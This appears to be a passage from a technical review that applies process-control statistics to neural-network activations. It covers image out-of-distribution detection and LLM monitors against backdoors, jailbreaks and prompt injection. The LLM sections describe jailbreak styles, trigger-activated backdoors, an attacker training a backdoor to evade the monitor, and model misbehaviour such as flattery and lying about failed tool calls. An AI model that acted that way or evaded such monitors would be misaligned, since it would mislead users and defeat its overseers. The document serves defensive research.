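On ResNet-50, normalising the length accounts for more of the improvement than the Gaussian kernel does. The kernel also depends on this normalisation. Without it, the Gaussian kernel with random coordinates had an AUROC of 0.51, about chance. On the transformer, the landmark version did no better than ViM, and Mahalanobis++ had a slightly lower miss rate (40%) and a higher AUROC (0.91).

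Kernel PCA also worked best near the output of ResNet-50. With landmarks, the AUROC was 0.68 at the first of the network's four blocks of layers, 0.81 at the third and 0.91 at the last. In the CIFAR-10 network above, by contrast, the kernel residual worked best at the earliest layer tested.

Computing the residual takes far less time and storage than searching for the most similar training image. In 2024 tests by Fang and colleagues, that search took about 16 milliseconds and used about 20 gigabytes of storage. The residual of normalised activations took 0.035 milliseconds and used 22 megabytes, and the version with random coordinates took 0.086 milliseconds and used 29 megabytes.

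Choosing γ is difficult in practice. If it is too large, every activation is nearly unrelated to every other, and the principal components mean little. If it is too small, kernel PCA approaches ordinary PCA. Fang and colleagues recommend tuning γ carefully and found that the landmark version is more sensitive to it than the random one. With only normal data, one can estimate the false-alarm rate for each γ, but not how many faults the monitor would miss.

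A residual can also supplement another detector. Fang and colleagues followed a 2023 method by Guan and colleagues, which multiplies an existing score by one minus the relative residual. On ResNet-50, combining the energy score with the length-normalised linear residual reduced the average miss rate from 58% to 50%, and using the kernel residual instead reduced it to 33%.

### Training with abnormal examples

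Factories usually fit a monitor only to data from healthy production, because faults are rare and future faults may not resemble past ones. Kernel PCA and the MVTec detector likewise fit their subspaces to normal data alone. In 2020 Ndiour and colleagues also fitted PCA to normal images, but they used a separate set of abnormal images, Tiny ImageNet, to choose settings such as the share of variance to keep.

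Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give up the practice altogether. Their method, RecOE, trains on both normal images and a collection of outliers. It learns one subspace for each group and computes an SPE from each, after normalising the activation and subtracting the group's mean:

abnormality score = SPE from the normal subspace − SPE from the outlier subspace

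An input is suspicious if the outlier subspace reconstructs it better than the normal one does. During training, one term of the objective makes each subspace fit its own group, a second penalises a subspace that reconstructs the other group too well, and a third penalises directions that the two subspaces share. The method also adjusts the network to make the two groups easier to separate, while continuing to train it on its classification task.

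On CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, RecOE missed 4.4% of abnormal images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Ordinary outlier exposure, which trains the network to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes, missed 13.8%. Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers, missed 19.6%.

On ImageNet, RecOE's average miss rate was 36%, compared with 62% for ordinary outlier exposure and 50% for Mahalanobis++. Most of the gain came from training the network. The miss rate was 47% when Shen and colleagues froze the network and learned only the two subspaces, and 38% when they trained the network but used only the normal subspace.

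Kernel PCA with landmarks also had a miss rate of 38% on the same four collections without using any outliers, and both methods had an AUROC of 0.91. The comparison is rough because the two papers report different results for the same softmax baseline, but it suggests that a method can reach this level without outliers.

RecOE's advantage also depends on how much the abnormal images differ from ImageNet's. When they were similar, RecOE missed 41% of them and Mahalanobis++ missed 71%. When they were dissimilar, Mahalanobis++ did better, missing 28% against RecOE's 31%. In another test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the normal data and 800 others as the outliers. RecOE had a lower miss rate than ordinary outlier exposure (64% against 69%) but a worse AUROC (0.81 against 0.86).

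In its full form, RecOE adjusts the network by training it on outliers. An operator who wants to monitor a network already in service therefore has to replace it with the adjusted version and retest that version on the original task.

### When the encoder makes a fault look normal

All these methods treat the activation as reliable. *Toward a better monitoring statistic for profile monitoring via variational autoencoders* (Sergin and Yan, 2021) examines what happens when the network that computes the activation is unreliable on faulty inputs. Sergin and Yan were monitoring a manufacturing process, with images of hot-rolled steel as their practical case, but their argument applies to any monitor that relies on a learned representation.

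A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder converts an input x into a normal distribution over a short list of latent variables z, with mean μ(x). The decoder converts z back into an approximation of x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encoder distributions that stray from a standard normal distribution, in which each latent variable has mean 0 and variance 1.

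Earlier work had derived pairs of monitoring statistics from these two parts of the training objective. A latent statistic measures how far the encoder's distribution for an input is from the standard normal one. A residual statistic measures how far the reconstruction is from the input. Sergin and Yan showed how the pair relates to T² and SPE when the decoder is linear, with reconstruction Wz and noise of variance σ² in each measurement. For x measured from the reference mean, the encoder then has an exact solution:

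μ(x) = (WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹Wᵀx

The latent statistic becomes ½‖μ(x)‖² plus a constant, and the residual statistic becomes proportional to ‖x − Wμ(x)‖² plus a constant. The constants move the control limits by the same amount as the statistics, so they don't affect which inputs raise an alarm.

Sergin and Yan call these equivalent to T² and SPE. Substituting the maximum-likelihood estimate of W shows that the match is very close when the noise is small, but not exact:

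‖μ(x)‖² = (1 − σ²/λ₁)t₁²/λ₁ + … + (1 − σ²/λₖ)tₖ²/λₖ

‖x − Wμ(x)‖² = SPE + (σ²/λ₁)²t₁² + … + (σ²/λₖ)²tₖ²

In the earlier three-measurement example, σ² is 0.04, the variance along the discarded direction. For point A, the first expression gives 1.96, compared with a T² of 2, and the second gives 0.362, compared with an SPE of 0.36.

In PCA, moving further from the mean along a retained direction always increases T². This is not guaranteed when the encoder and decoder are nonlinear. A neural encoder trained only on normal inputs has no constraint on its output for other inputs. An input far outside the normal range can therefore receive latent values typical of normal inputs, and the latent statistic then misses it.

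To test this, Sergin and Yan simulated 64-by-64-pixel images of a dome. The dome's horizontal position and radius varied between normal images, which gave them a true two-dimensional latent space to compare with the learned one. Measured in image widths, the position had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the radius had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.025. They also added random noise to every pixel.

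Two of the four faults shifted the true latent variables by changing the average position or radius. The other two added a constant to every pixel or multiplied every pixel by a constant, changes that the latent variables don't describe. The training, validation and test sets each contained 500 images, as did the set for each fault. The control limit was the 95th percentile of the statistic on the validation images, which were not used to fit the network's weights.

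They then varied one true quantity at a time and plotted the encoder's output. The learned latent space was a distorted version of the true one, most distorted at extreme values. The latent statistic would probably fail to detect domes with a very small radius, even though radius was one of the two quantities the encoder had to represent.

The decoder's limitations make the residual statistic more useful. The decoder has learned to produce only normal images, and its output became distorted for points more than two or three standard deviations from the centre of the latent space. If the encoder gives a tiny dome the latent values of an ordinary one, the decoder produces an image unlike the tiny dome, so the residual is large. The residual can therefore detect both kinds of fault. Sergin and Yan recommend dropping the latent statistic entirely because it adds false alarms and contributes little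 to detection.

Their residual statistic also takes little compute. The simplest approximation of the expected reconstruction error decodes only the mean μ(x), so it needs one pass each through the encoder and decoder. Averaging the error over many random draws of z would require a decoder pass for each draw. A second approximation adds a correction for how sharply the error curves around μ(x).

The protection depends on comparing the reconstruction with the original input. A residual on a classifier's features compares an activation with its reconstruction from the principal components, and both are computed after the encoder. If the network gives a faulty input the same activation as a normal one, SPE and every other statistic computed on that activation will be the same for both. This may have happened in Malinovskaya and colleagues' experiment on text, where new types of question often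 had activations similar to those of known types at the monitored layer.

Measuring the residual in the input also has limitations. It works only if the decoder reconstructs abnormal inputs poorly, which neural networks tend to do but aren't guaranteed to do. And a classifier usually has no decoder, so an operator would have to train one.

### Which statistic suits which network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier provide the broadest comparison of distance and residual scores. They tested VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch by three methods, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They sorted the abnormal datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the normal images in CLIP's representation. For each setting, they identified the scores statistically indistinguishable from the best.

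| Network | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, trained from scratch | Class scores | Similarity to class means, distance to class boundaries, energy | Similarity to class means, distance to class boundaries, nearest neighbours |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | Mixed, including PCA residual, ViM and Mahalanobis++ | Mainly kernel PCA residual | PCA residual, ViM and a score based on class probabilities |

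The training method changed some of these results. With Deep Gamblers, which lets the network abstain, the Mahalanobis distance and the PCA residual were also among the best scores for VGG-13 on far images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the pattern to neural collapse, the tendency of activations near the output to cluster tightly around their class means, and of each mean to align with the classifier's weights for that class. One measure of the mismatch between means and weights, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. Position relative to the class means describes a normal activation well when collapse is strong, but when it is weak, activations keep more of the variation learned in pretraining and residual scores do better.

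This is a correlation, and the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, because the convolutional network was not pretrained. The ResNet-50 results also show that a residual score can work on a convolutional network if the analyst normalises the activations and allows for curvature.

Using a subspace for the predicted class instead of one for all classes improved the PCA residual in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on transformers. On convolutional networks, the Mahalanobis distance improved in 50 of 64 comparisons when activations were first projected onto a single principal subspace. The distance computed after that projection is close to T² on the retained components.

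Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use measurements of a new network's collapse, which require only training data, to predict which scores would work on it. They fitted the predictor to results from VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The best score on the predictor's shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single choice did. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. For those networks, an engineer still needs examples of abnormal inputs to choose between a distance and a residual, even if the monitor learns only from normal ones.

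## Monitoring single prompts in language models

A language model computes a separate activation for every token at every layer, so monitoring a prompt requires choosing which ones to measure. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) combines all the layers at one token, while *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses one layer and one direction. Both methods use 200 harmless prompts to define what is normal. Min and colleagues' final score is a form of Hotelling's distance, and Llorente-Saguer's amounts to a control chart of a single angle, though neither paper presents its method as process control.

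### Choosing the measurement and the reference

Both monitors use the vector of the prompt's last token. In these models a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole prompt. It is also available before the model writes anything, so an operator can block a response before it starts.

The main alternative to reading the last token of the prompt is to average over tokens. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the vectors at the second-to-last layer. An average depends less on how a prompt ends, but it dilutes a brief anomaly, as pooling does in image networks. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, judge the answer, so they read the last token of the response, which is available only once the response is complete.

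Detectors of this kind typically use a single layer, according to the survey of earlier work in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Choosing that layer is hard without examples of the attack. In Min and colleagues' tests, the most informative layer ranged from 3 to 45, depending on the model and the attack.

The designer can also measure the change between layers instead of the raw activation. The residual stream is a running total, so an unusual update at layer 5 generally persists in the activations of later layers. Subtracting each layer's activation from the next one's leaves only what the later layer added. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on one model, and this difference best separated attacked prompts from clean ones. The design therefore relied on attacked prompts, although fitting the monitor requires only normal data.

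The choice of reference prompts also matters because a harmless prompt unlike any of them can raise a false alarm. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured such false alarms by including harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili in their benchmark. They suggest that developers add harmless anomalies to the training data so that similar ones no longer look unusual.

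The problem can be serious. When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar but harmless kinds of text to their test data, one of their detectors had an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.75 on six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rate harmful inputs as less unusual than harmless ones. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful and unfamiliar harmless data raised the AUROC above 0.96 on every model, but the detector then no longer learned from normal data alone.

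### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting step by step

Min and colleagues' method starts with the change δ that each layer makes to the activation of the prompt's last token. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, δ has 4,096 coordinates per layer. A full covariance matrix estimated from 200 prompts would have no inverse, so they use a diagonal one. The score for one layer is

s = √[((δ₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((δₚ − μₚ)/σₚ)²]

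where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate *i* over the 200 clean prompts. Dividing by σᵢ gives the most weight to coordinates that normally change little, because Min and colleagues expect attacks to show there. MacGregor and Kourti distrusted low-variance directions for the opposite reason, that they mostly contain noise.

Scores differ in scale between layers. The next step therefore subtracts each layer's average score on the clean prompts and divides by the standard deviation. This gives a list z with one number per layer, 28 to 48 numbers in the models tested. The monitor combines them into

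D = √(zᵀ S*⁻¹ z)

Here S* is the covariance matrix of the layer scores after Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, so D² is Hotelling's T² with layers as the measurements. D² increases when a layer's change is unusually large and also when it is unusually close to typical, because both move z away from zero.

D discounts weak anomalies spread over several correlated layers, although Min and colleagues argue that it detects them. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9 and both are two standard deviations high. D is then 2.05, hardly more than the 2 that either layer would give alone. If one score is two standard deviations high and the other is two low, D is 8.9. Like T² with factory sensors, D is most sensitive to scores that depart from the layers' usual correlation.

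Min and colleagues set the alarm limit from leave-one-out scores. For each of the 200 clean prompts, they re-estimate S* from the other 199 and recompute D. The limit is the 90th percentile of these scores, which gives a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. If a new prompt's score exceeds the limit, the system withholds the model's answer and returns a standard message. The monitor changes the model's speed by less than 0.1%.

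### Detecting backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Min and colleagues tested backdoors that made a model insult the user or refuse harmless requests. They covered seven ways of planting each backdoor in four models, or 56 combinations, and tested each combination on about 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. Without a defence, the backdoors worked on 98% to 100% of prompts with the trigger on average.

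| Model | Layers | Attacks that still succeeded, two combinations excluded | Attacks that still succeeded, all combinations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The two excluded combinations are an insult backdoor with randomly selected triggers in Llama-3 and the same backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B. The monitor missed 77% of triggered prompts in Llama-3 and 77.5% in Qwen2.5-14B. The best single layer had an AUROC of only 0.67 because activations for clean and triggered prompts overlapped almost completely.

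Min and colleagues excluded these cases because the models also showed backdoor-like behaviour on clean prompts, whereas the method assumes that a backdoor stays hidden until triggered. In process-control terms, the reference data came from a process that was already out of control. The averages over all combinations better describe what the monitor achieves on its own, because an operator who runs only the monitor would get no warning that the reference data was bad, although ordinary testing might well reveal a model that insults users without a trigger.

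Monitoring every layer can improve or worsen detection. Min and colleagues compared the full method with a version that monitors only the third layer from the end. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer version missed 14.2% of attacks on average and 70% in one combination, where the full method missed none. On Llama-3, the two versions had similar averages, but for one refusal backdoor the full method missed 30% of triggered prompts and the single-layer version missed 0.5%. This is probably because normal variation in the other layers diluted the signal.

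A monitor that uses several layers is also harder to evade. Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the monitor and trains the backdoor to keep D low. On Llama-3, moderate pressure to keep D low did not affect detection for any of three triggers. Under the strongest pressure, the full method missed 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of prompts with the three triggers, while the single-layer version missed 90% to 100%.

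### Detecting jailbreaks and injected instructions

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Min and colleagues applied the monitor to unmodified models and tried three kinds of jailbreak. The first row of the table covers prompts that tell the model to act as an unrestricted AI, the second harmful requests followed by an optimised string of gibberish, and the third requests presented as a creative exercise. The fourth row is a control that uses undisguised harmful requests.

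| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gibberish ending | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Creative exercise | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request only | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts (false alarms) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On the three smaller models, the monitor flagged disguised requests more often than undisguised ones, so it may be reacting partly to unusual wording and format. A test on harmless prompts with similar wording, such as an innocent role-play, would help to settle this, but Min and colleagues don't report one. The models do respond differently to harmful content itself. A detector trained on labelled examples of each attack had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the undisguised requests in all four models, compared with 0.65 for the monitor on Llama-3. However, that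 detector has to run the model 65 to 113 times per prompt.

A prompt injection hides an instruction in material the model is asked to process, such as an email. The monitor detected every injected instruction to switch to an unrelated task, in both emails and programming questions. Malicious code was equally easy to detect in emails, but it stands out less among other code, and its detection rate in programming questions was 43% on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one example on Llama-3, a clean programming question had a D of 4.24 and the version with malicious code had a D of 3.65, both below the limit of 5.57.

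A limit fitted to general instructions didn't work for emails or programming questions, so Min and colleagues refitted the monitor for these tests on 80 clean prompts of the matching kind. The injected prompts were longer than the clean ones, but the score tended to rise less when the added text was longer, so length alone doesn't explain the detections.

### More false alarms than intended

In the backdoor tests, mean false-alarm rates ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%, all above the nominal 10%. The rates ranged from 13% to 22% for jailbreaks and from 13% to 19% for injections.

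Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation from calibrating on only 200 prompts. Such variation would move a measured rate up or down by roughly three percentage points, but the rate was above 10% for 53 of the 56 backdoor combinations and below it for only two. This imbalance suggests a bias, although the combinations may have shared many prompts and so may not be independent evidence.

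The leave-one-out step is one source of bias because it refits only the covariance between layers, so the held-out prompt still contributes to the means and standard deviations of the 4,096 coordinates. If those coordinates were Gaussian and independent, s² would average 4,076 on the reference prompts and 4,158 on new ones. This 2% difference is about 0.9 standard deviations of s² and occurs at every layer. Real coordinates are correlated, so scores on normal prompts vary more and the difference matters less, but it still raises D on new prompts. Repeating every step without the held-out prompt, or setting the limit on separate clean prompts, would remove the bias.

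### LatentBiopsy: an angle to one principal component

Llorente-Saguer's method, LatentBiopsy, uses far less of the activation. It takes 200 prompts from Alpaca-Cleaned, a collection of ordinary instructions, and finds the first principal component c of their last-token activations at one layer. For a new activation x, it computes the angle θ to that component:

cos θ = (x · c)/‖x‖

Dividing by ‖x‖ removes the effect of the activation's length, as Mahalanobis++ does. The method then fits a normal distribution to the 200 reference angles, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and scores a prompt by its negative log-likelihood:

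score = (θ − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

An alarm limit on this score is equivalent to two limits on θ, equally far above and below μ, as on a Shewhart chart. The method needs only one direction, one mean and one standard deviation, so a small reference set is enough. With about 100 prompts, the AUROC was above 0.90 at nearly all layers. Using angles to two, three or four components instead of one lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06.

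Llorente-Saguer tested two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, in three versions each: the original pretrained model, one tuned to follow instructions, and one edited to remove its ability to refuse requests. The score separated 520 harmful prompts from 520 ordinary ones with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964. The edited versions did about as well as the instruction-tuned ones, so the score doesn't depend on the model's refusal mechanism.

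### Why the score has two sides

In the pretrained Qwen3.5 model, the average angle was 67° for ordinary prompts and 104° for harmful ones. In the pretrained Qwen2.5 model, it was 104° for ordinary prompts and 78° for harmful ones. A rule that raised an alarm only for large angles would work on the first model and fail on the second. The two-sided score works on both without needing harmful examples to show whether their angles are larger or smaller than those of ordinary prompts.

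The reversal may only reflect the arbitrary sign of a principal component, though Llorente-Saguer treats it as an unexplained difference between the model families. The vectors c and −c describe the same axis of variation, and software chooses between them by convention. Reversing c changes every angle θ to 180° − θ. The averages in the Qwen3.5 model would then be 113° for ordinary prompts and 76° for harmful ones, close to the values in Qwen2.5. The two-sided score is the same for either sign, so it is the right choice whether or not the sign explains the reversal.

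### How far to trust the LatentBiopsy results

Despite the high AUROC, a traditional control limit at three standard deviations would catch almost none of the harmful prompts. This is because, in all six models, these prompts were on average only 2.3 to 2.5 standard deviations from the mean for ordinary prompts, and their angles varied little, with a standard deviation of 2° to 3°.

A looser limit caught 90% of harmful prompts, and between 87.5% and 92.8% of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of harmful and ordinary prompts, 7% to 13% of ordinary prompts raised an alarm. The fitted normal distribution would predict about 3%, so it is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate. Llorente-Saguer doesn't propose a calibrated limit but lists one among the requirements for deployment.

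The harmful and ordinary prompts also came from collections that were written differently. Llorente-Saguer thinks the harmful prompts most likely have a narrow range of angles because those in AdvBench, the harmful collection, follow a similar template. The detector may therefore be detecting the template. Since it reads only the last token, even a difference in how the prompts end could separate the two groups.

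A further test used 250 harmless prompts with aggressive wording, and the score separated them perfectly from the harmful ones. The score is therefore unlikely to be reacting to aggressive words, but those prompts came from a third collection, so it could still be reacting to writing style. A stronger test would compare harmful and harmless requests written to the same template.

Llorente-Saguer chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the harmful evaluation prompts, which makes the reported result somewhat optimistic. This bias is limited, since the AUROC was above 0.88 at every layer and varied by less than 0.08 within each model. A larger limitation is that both models have fewer than a billion parameters and come from the same developer. The evidence so far is also limited to one author's preprint.

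### T² and SPE under other names

No published work seems to apply explicit T² or SPE charts to language-model activations. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes running the two charts together with jointly adjusted limits, but its data come from processes such as a simulated chemical plant. However, several language-model monitors compute one of the two statistics or something close to it.

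*TrajGuard* (2026) comes closest to T². It projects activations onto principal components and computes a Mahalanobis distance in that subspace with a shrunken covariance matrix. It does this separately for a harmless and a malicious reference set, so it needs examples of attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also tests a distance restricted to the top principal components, using only trusted data.

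Chen and colleagues tested a score related to each statistic, using about 206,000 safe examples per model. The first is the full Mahalanobis distance. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands and then reconstructs the activation from them. They sorted the safe examples into clusters and adjusted the autoencoder for each cluster. The second score is the length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, which is the square root of SPE but with a nonlinear reconstruction.

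The table gives the ranges across six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. The harmful data included harmful requests, hateful language and several kinds of jailbreak.

| Score | AUROC | Detection at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full Mahalanobis distance | 0.76–0.91 | 26–64% |
| Sparse-autoencoder residual | 0.79–0.92 | 36–72% |
| Classifier trained on labelled harmful examples | 0.97–0.99 | 88–96% |

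The residual had the higher AUROC on five of the six models, though by less than 0.01 on three of them. Because neither monitor relies on examples of harm, both miss many inputs that a trained classifier catches. These AUROCs are also lower than Llorente-Saguer's, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues' safe set included the harmless portions of their evaluation collections, which made differences in writing style less useful for separating harmful inputs from harmless ones.

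Anomaly detection can help a trained classifier catch new kinds of harm. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour that the training set lacked, including extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. At a low false-alarm rate, the classifier alone caught 39% of cases on average. Adding a Mahalanobis detector and a measure of how improbable the text is raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

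### False statements

False answers are harder to detect because the questions that prompt them may be ordinary. Min and colleagues tested their monitor on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, with a reference drawn from the same set. Its AUROC for detecting questions that the model got wrong was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models, close to chance. The monitor runs on the prompt before the model has written anything, and Min and colleagues argue that this kind of error develops while the model generates its answer.

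Other detectors therefore use activations from the answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes Mahalanobis distances computed on activations averaged over the generated tokens. One version subtracts the distance to a broad collection of general text, like Ren and colleagues' relative distance for images. *D-Score* (2026) applies a decomposition related to PCA to the activations of a single text. It counts the directions that are large compared with the largest one, and flags a text with too many as likely to contain an unsupported claim. This measures how varied the activations are within the text, whereas T² and SPE measure how far an activation lies from a reference.

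Some detectors use PCA without defining a normal region. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) looks for a subspace associated with false statements in an unlabelled mixture of true and false ones. A large component along that subspace is a sign of falsehood instead of normal variation, because the mixture isn't a clean reference set. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages activations over the response, reduces them with PCA, and trains a classifier on labelled examples. PCA here only limits the number of weights the classifier has to learn.

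Detection remains difficult even with labelled examples. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, trained classifiers on activation features from normal and abnormal examples. The classifiers averaged 97% accuracy for jailbreaks and 92% for backdoors, but 83% for false or nonsensical answers.

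## Monitoring a stream: slow drift, dependent tokens and batches

The monitors described so far test each input separately. They can miss a small, lasting change because no single input looks unusual enough to raise an alarm, even when a hundred inputs together would show the change clearly. Process engineers detect such changes by combining observations over time. This is harder with activations because successive tokens of a text depend on one another.

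### Accumulating evidence of a small shift

Suppose a T² chart covers two directions with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the mean shifts by half a standard deviation along one of them. The shift adds its squared size, 0.25, to the average T², which rises from 2 to 2.25, while the limit is 9.21. The alarm rate rises from 1% to about 1.6% of observations. The average wait for an alarm falls from 100 observations to 62, so an operator would hardly notice the difference.

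The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) replaces each observation with a running average in which recent observations count most:

z_t = *w*(x_t − m) + (1 − *w*)z_{t−1}

Here x_t is the new observation, m is the reference mean and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The chart plots the T² of z_t. With *w* = 1, it is the ordinary T² chart.

If the observations are independent, the variance of the running average settles at *w*/(2 − *w*) times the original variance, which is 1/19 for *w* = 0.1. A lasting shift eventually appears in the average at full size. Its squared size relative to the smaller variance is therefore 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, and each smoothed value has about a 26% chance of exceeding 9.21. Successive smoothed values are computed from mostly the same observations, so engineers usually find the limit for a chosen average run length by simulation.

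The smoothed statistic responds slowly. Its squared size is about 2.0 ten observations after the shift and about 3.7 after twenty. Smoothing also hides isolated events. One observation five standard deviations from the mean adds 25 to an ordinary T² but only 4.75 to the smoothed one, so catching both single attacks and drift requires both charts.

The chart averages the vectors before squaring them so that random deviations in opposite directions cancel. If it averaged the T² values instead, the half-deviation shift would raise the average by only about half of that average's standard deviation. But real departures can cancel too, if two kinds of attack move activations in opposite directions. Dilution also remains a problem, because T² over 1,000 directions has a standard deviation of about 45, which would hide even the smoothed shift of 4.75.

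A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations instead of averaging them. For one standardized measurement, it subtracts an allowance from each deviation, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. With an allowance of 0.25, a shift of 0.5 raises the total by an average of 0.25 per observation. Multivariate versions keep a running vector and shorten it by the allowance at each step. Chang and Ghafariasl credit Crosier with introducing the first of these versions in 1988.

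### When observations depend on one another

Tokens within a text depend on each other, though prompts from unrelated users may be nearly independent. The simplest model of this dependence is a first-order autoregression, in which each observation's deviation from the mean is a fraction φ of the previous deviation plus a new random error. With φ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 two steps apart and 0.125 three steps apart.

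Positive correlation between tokens makes their average less precise. The variance of a long average is 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3 times the value for independent tokens. Dividing the covariance of single tokens by the number of tokens therefore makes T² about three times too large on average. With two directions, this raises a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% to about 22%. The MEWMA has the same problem, since its variance with *w* = 0.1 is 2.6 times the value for independent data.

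An engineer can avoid this error by estimating the covariance from averages over whole normal prompts of similar length, because those averages already include the dependence between tokens. Even then, an average over 300 such tokens is only about as precise as one over 100 independent tokens.

Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart*, calculated the effect of dependence between successive readings for two or three measurements. Each plotted point was an average of 3, 7 or 15 successive readings, and the intended in-control run length was 370. When the chart was designed for independent readings, its run length fell further below this target as the dependence grew. Using the correct covariance of the average restored the run length, but the chart still detected shifts more slowly than with independent readings. In one case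 with 15 readings per sample, every measurement shifted by half the standard deviation of its random error. The chart took an average of 2.2 samples to detect this shift when readings were independent and 67.8 when φ was 0.7. This is partly because φ = 0.7 nearly doubles the variance of each reading while the shift stays the same size.

These results assume that the engineer knows all the parameters and that successive samples are far enough apart to be independent. An activation monitor does not automatically meet either assumption.

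### Forecast residuals and time-lagged components

The crudest remedy is to keep only every tenth observation, which removes most short-range correlation but makes the chart ten times slower to react. A common alternative is to forecast each observation from earlier ones and chart the forecast errors. If the forecasting model is correct, these errors are independent and the usual limits apply. They are also called residuals, but they are unrelated to the residual subspace of PCA.

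However, the forecast adjusts to the shift. With φ = 0.7, the first reading after a one-unit shift has an average forecast error of one unit. By the next reading, the previous observation has shifted too, so the forecast moves by 0.7 and the average error falls to 0.3. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found that charting the original readings with the correct covariance detected shifts faster than charting the residuals in every case they compared. With two strongly correlated measurements, φ = 0.7 and samples of three, the direct chart took an average of 95.4 samples to detect a shift of one error standard deviation in each measurement, while the residual chart took 227.9. In 10,000 simulations of this case, the direct chart signalled first 67.7% of the time and the residual chart 27.4%. The gap in detection time narrowed with longer samples. For samples of 15, the direct chart took an average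 of 33.8 samples and the residual chart 49.4.

Forecasting models also need many coefficients in high dimensions. A one-lag model has about 16.8 million coefficients for 4,096 coordinates but only 100 for ten principal-component scores, so reducing the dimension of activations first is almost unavoidable.

Dynamic PCA builds time into the PCA model by joining each observation to one or more earlier ones and fitting PCA to the longer vectors. The analyst then computes T² and SPE as before. Suppose a single measurement has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with its previous value. The pair then has variance 1.9 along the direction in which both values move together and 0.1 along the direction in which they differ. A jump from 1.5 to −1.5 gives an SPE of 4.5, far above the 1% limit of 0.66, although neither reading is unusual on its own. But each extra lag adds another full set of coordinates,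 and successive values of the statistics still depend on each other because they share readings.

### Testing every token of a response

A monitor that checks each token as a model writes can stop a harmful response partway through, but every check can raise a false alarm. With a 1% false alarm rate per token, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 independent tokens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Dependence between tokens usually makes alarms cluster, which lowers this chance. If the 500 tokens behaved like 100 independent ones, it would still be 63%.

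Keeping the rate at 1% per response would require a rate of about 0.002% per token. A conformal limit that strict needs at least 49,999 calibration tokens, and tokens from the same text aren't exchangeable with those from another. A simpler method is to treat the whole response as one observation and record only its highest score. The engineer can then set the limit from the highest scores of normal responses, however strongly the tokens within each response depend on one another. A 1% rate requires at least 99 such responses.

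The highest token score in a response tends to increase with the response's length. A limit that gives a 1% false-alarm rate for responses of 200 independent tokens gives 9.6% for responses of 2,000, so the calibration responses need to match the monitored ones in length.

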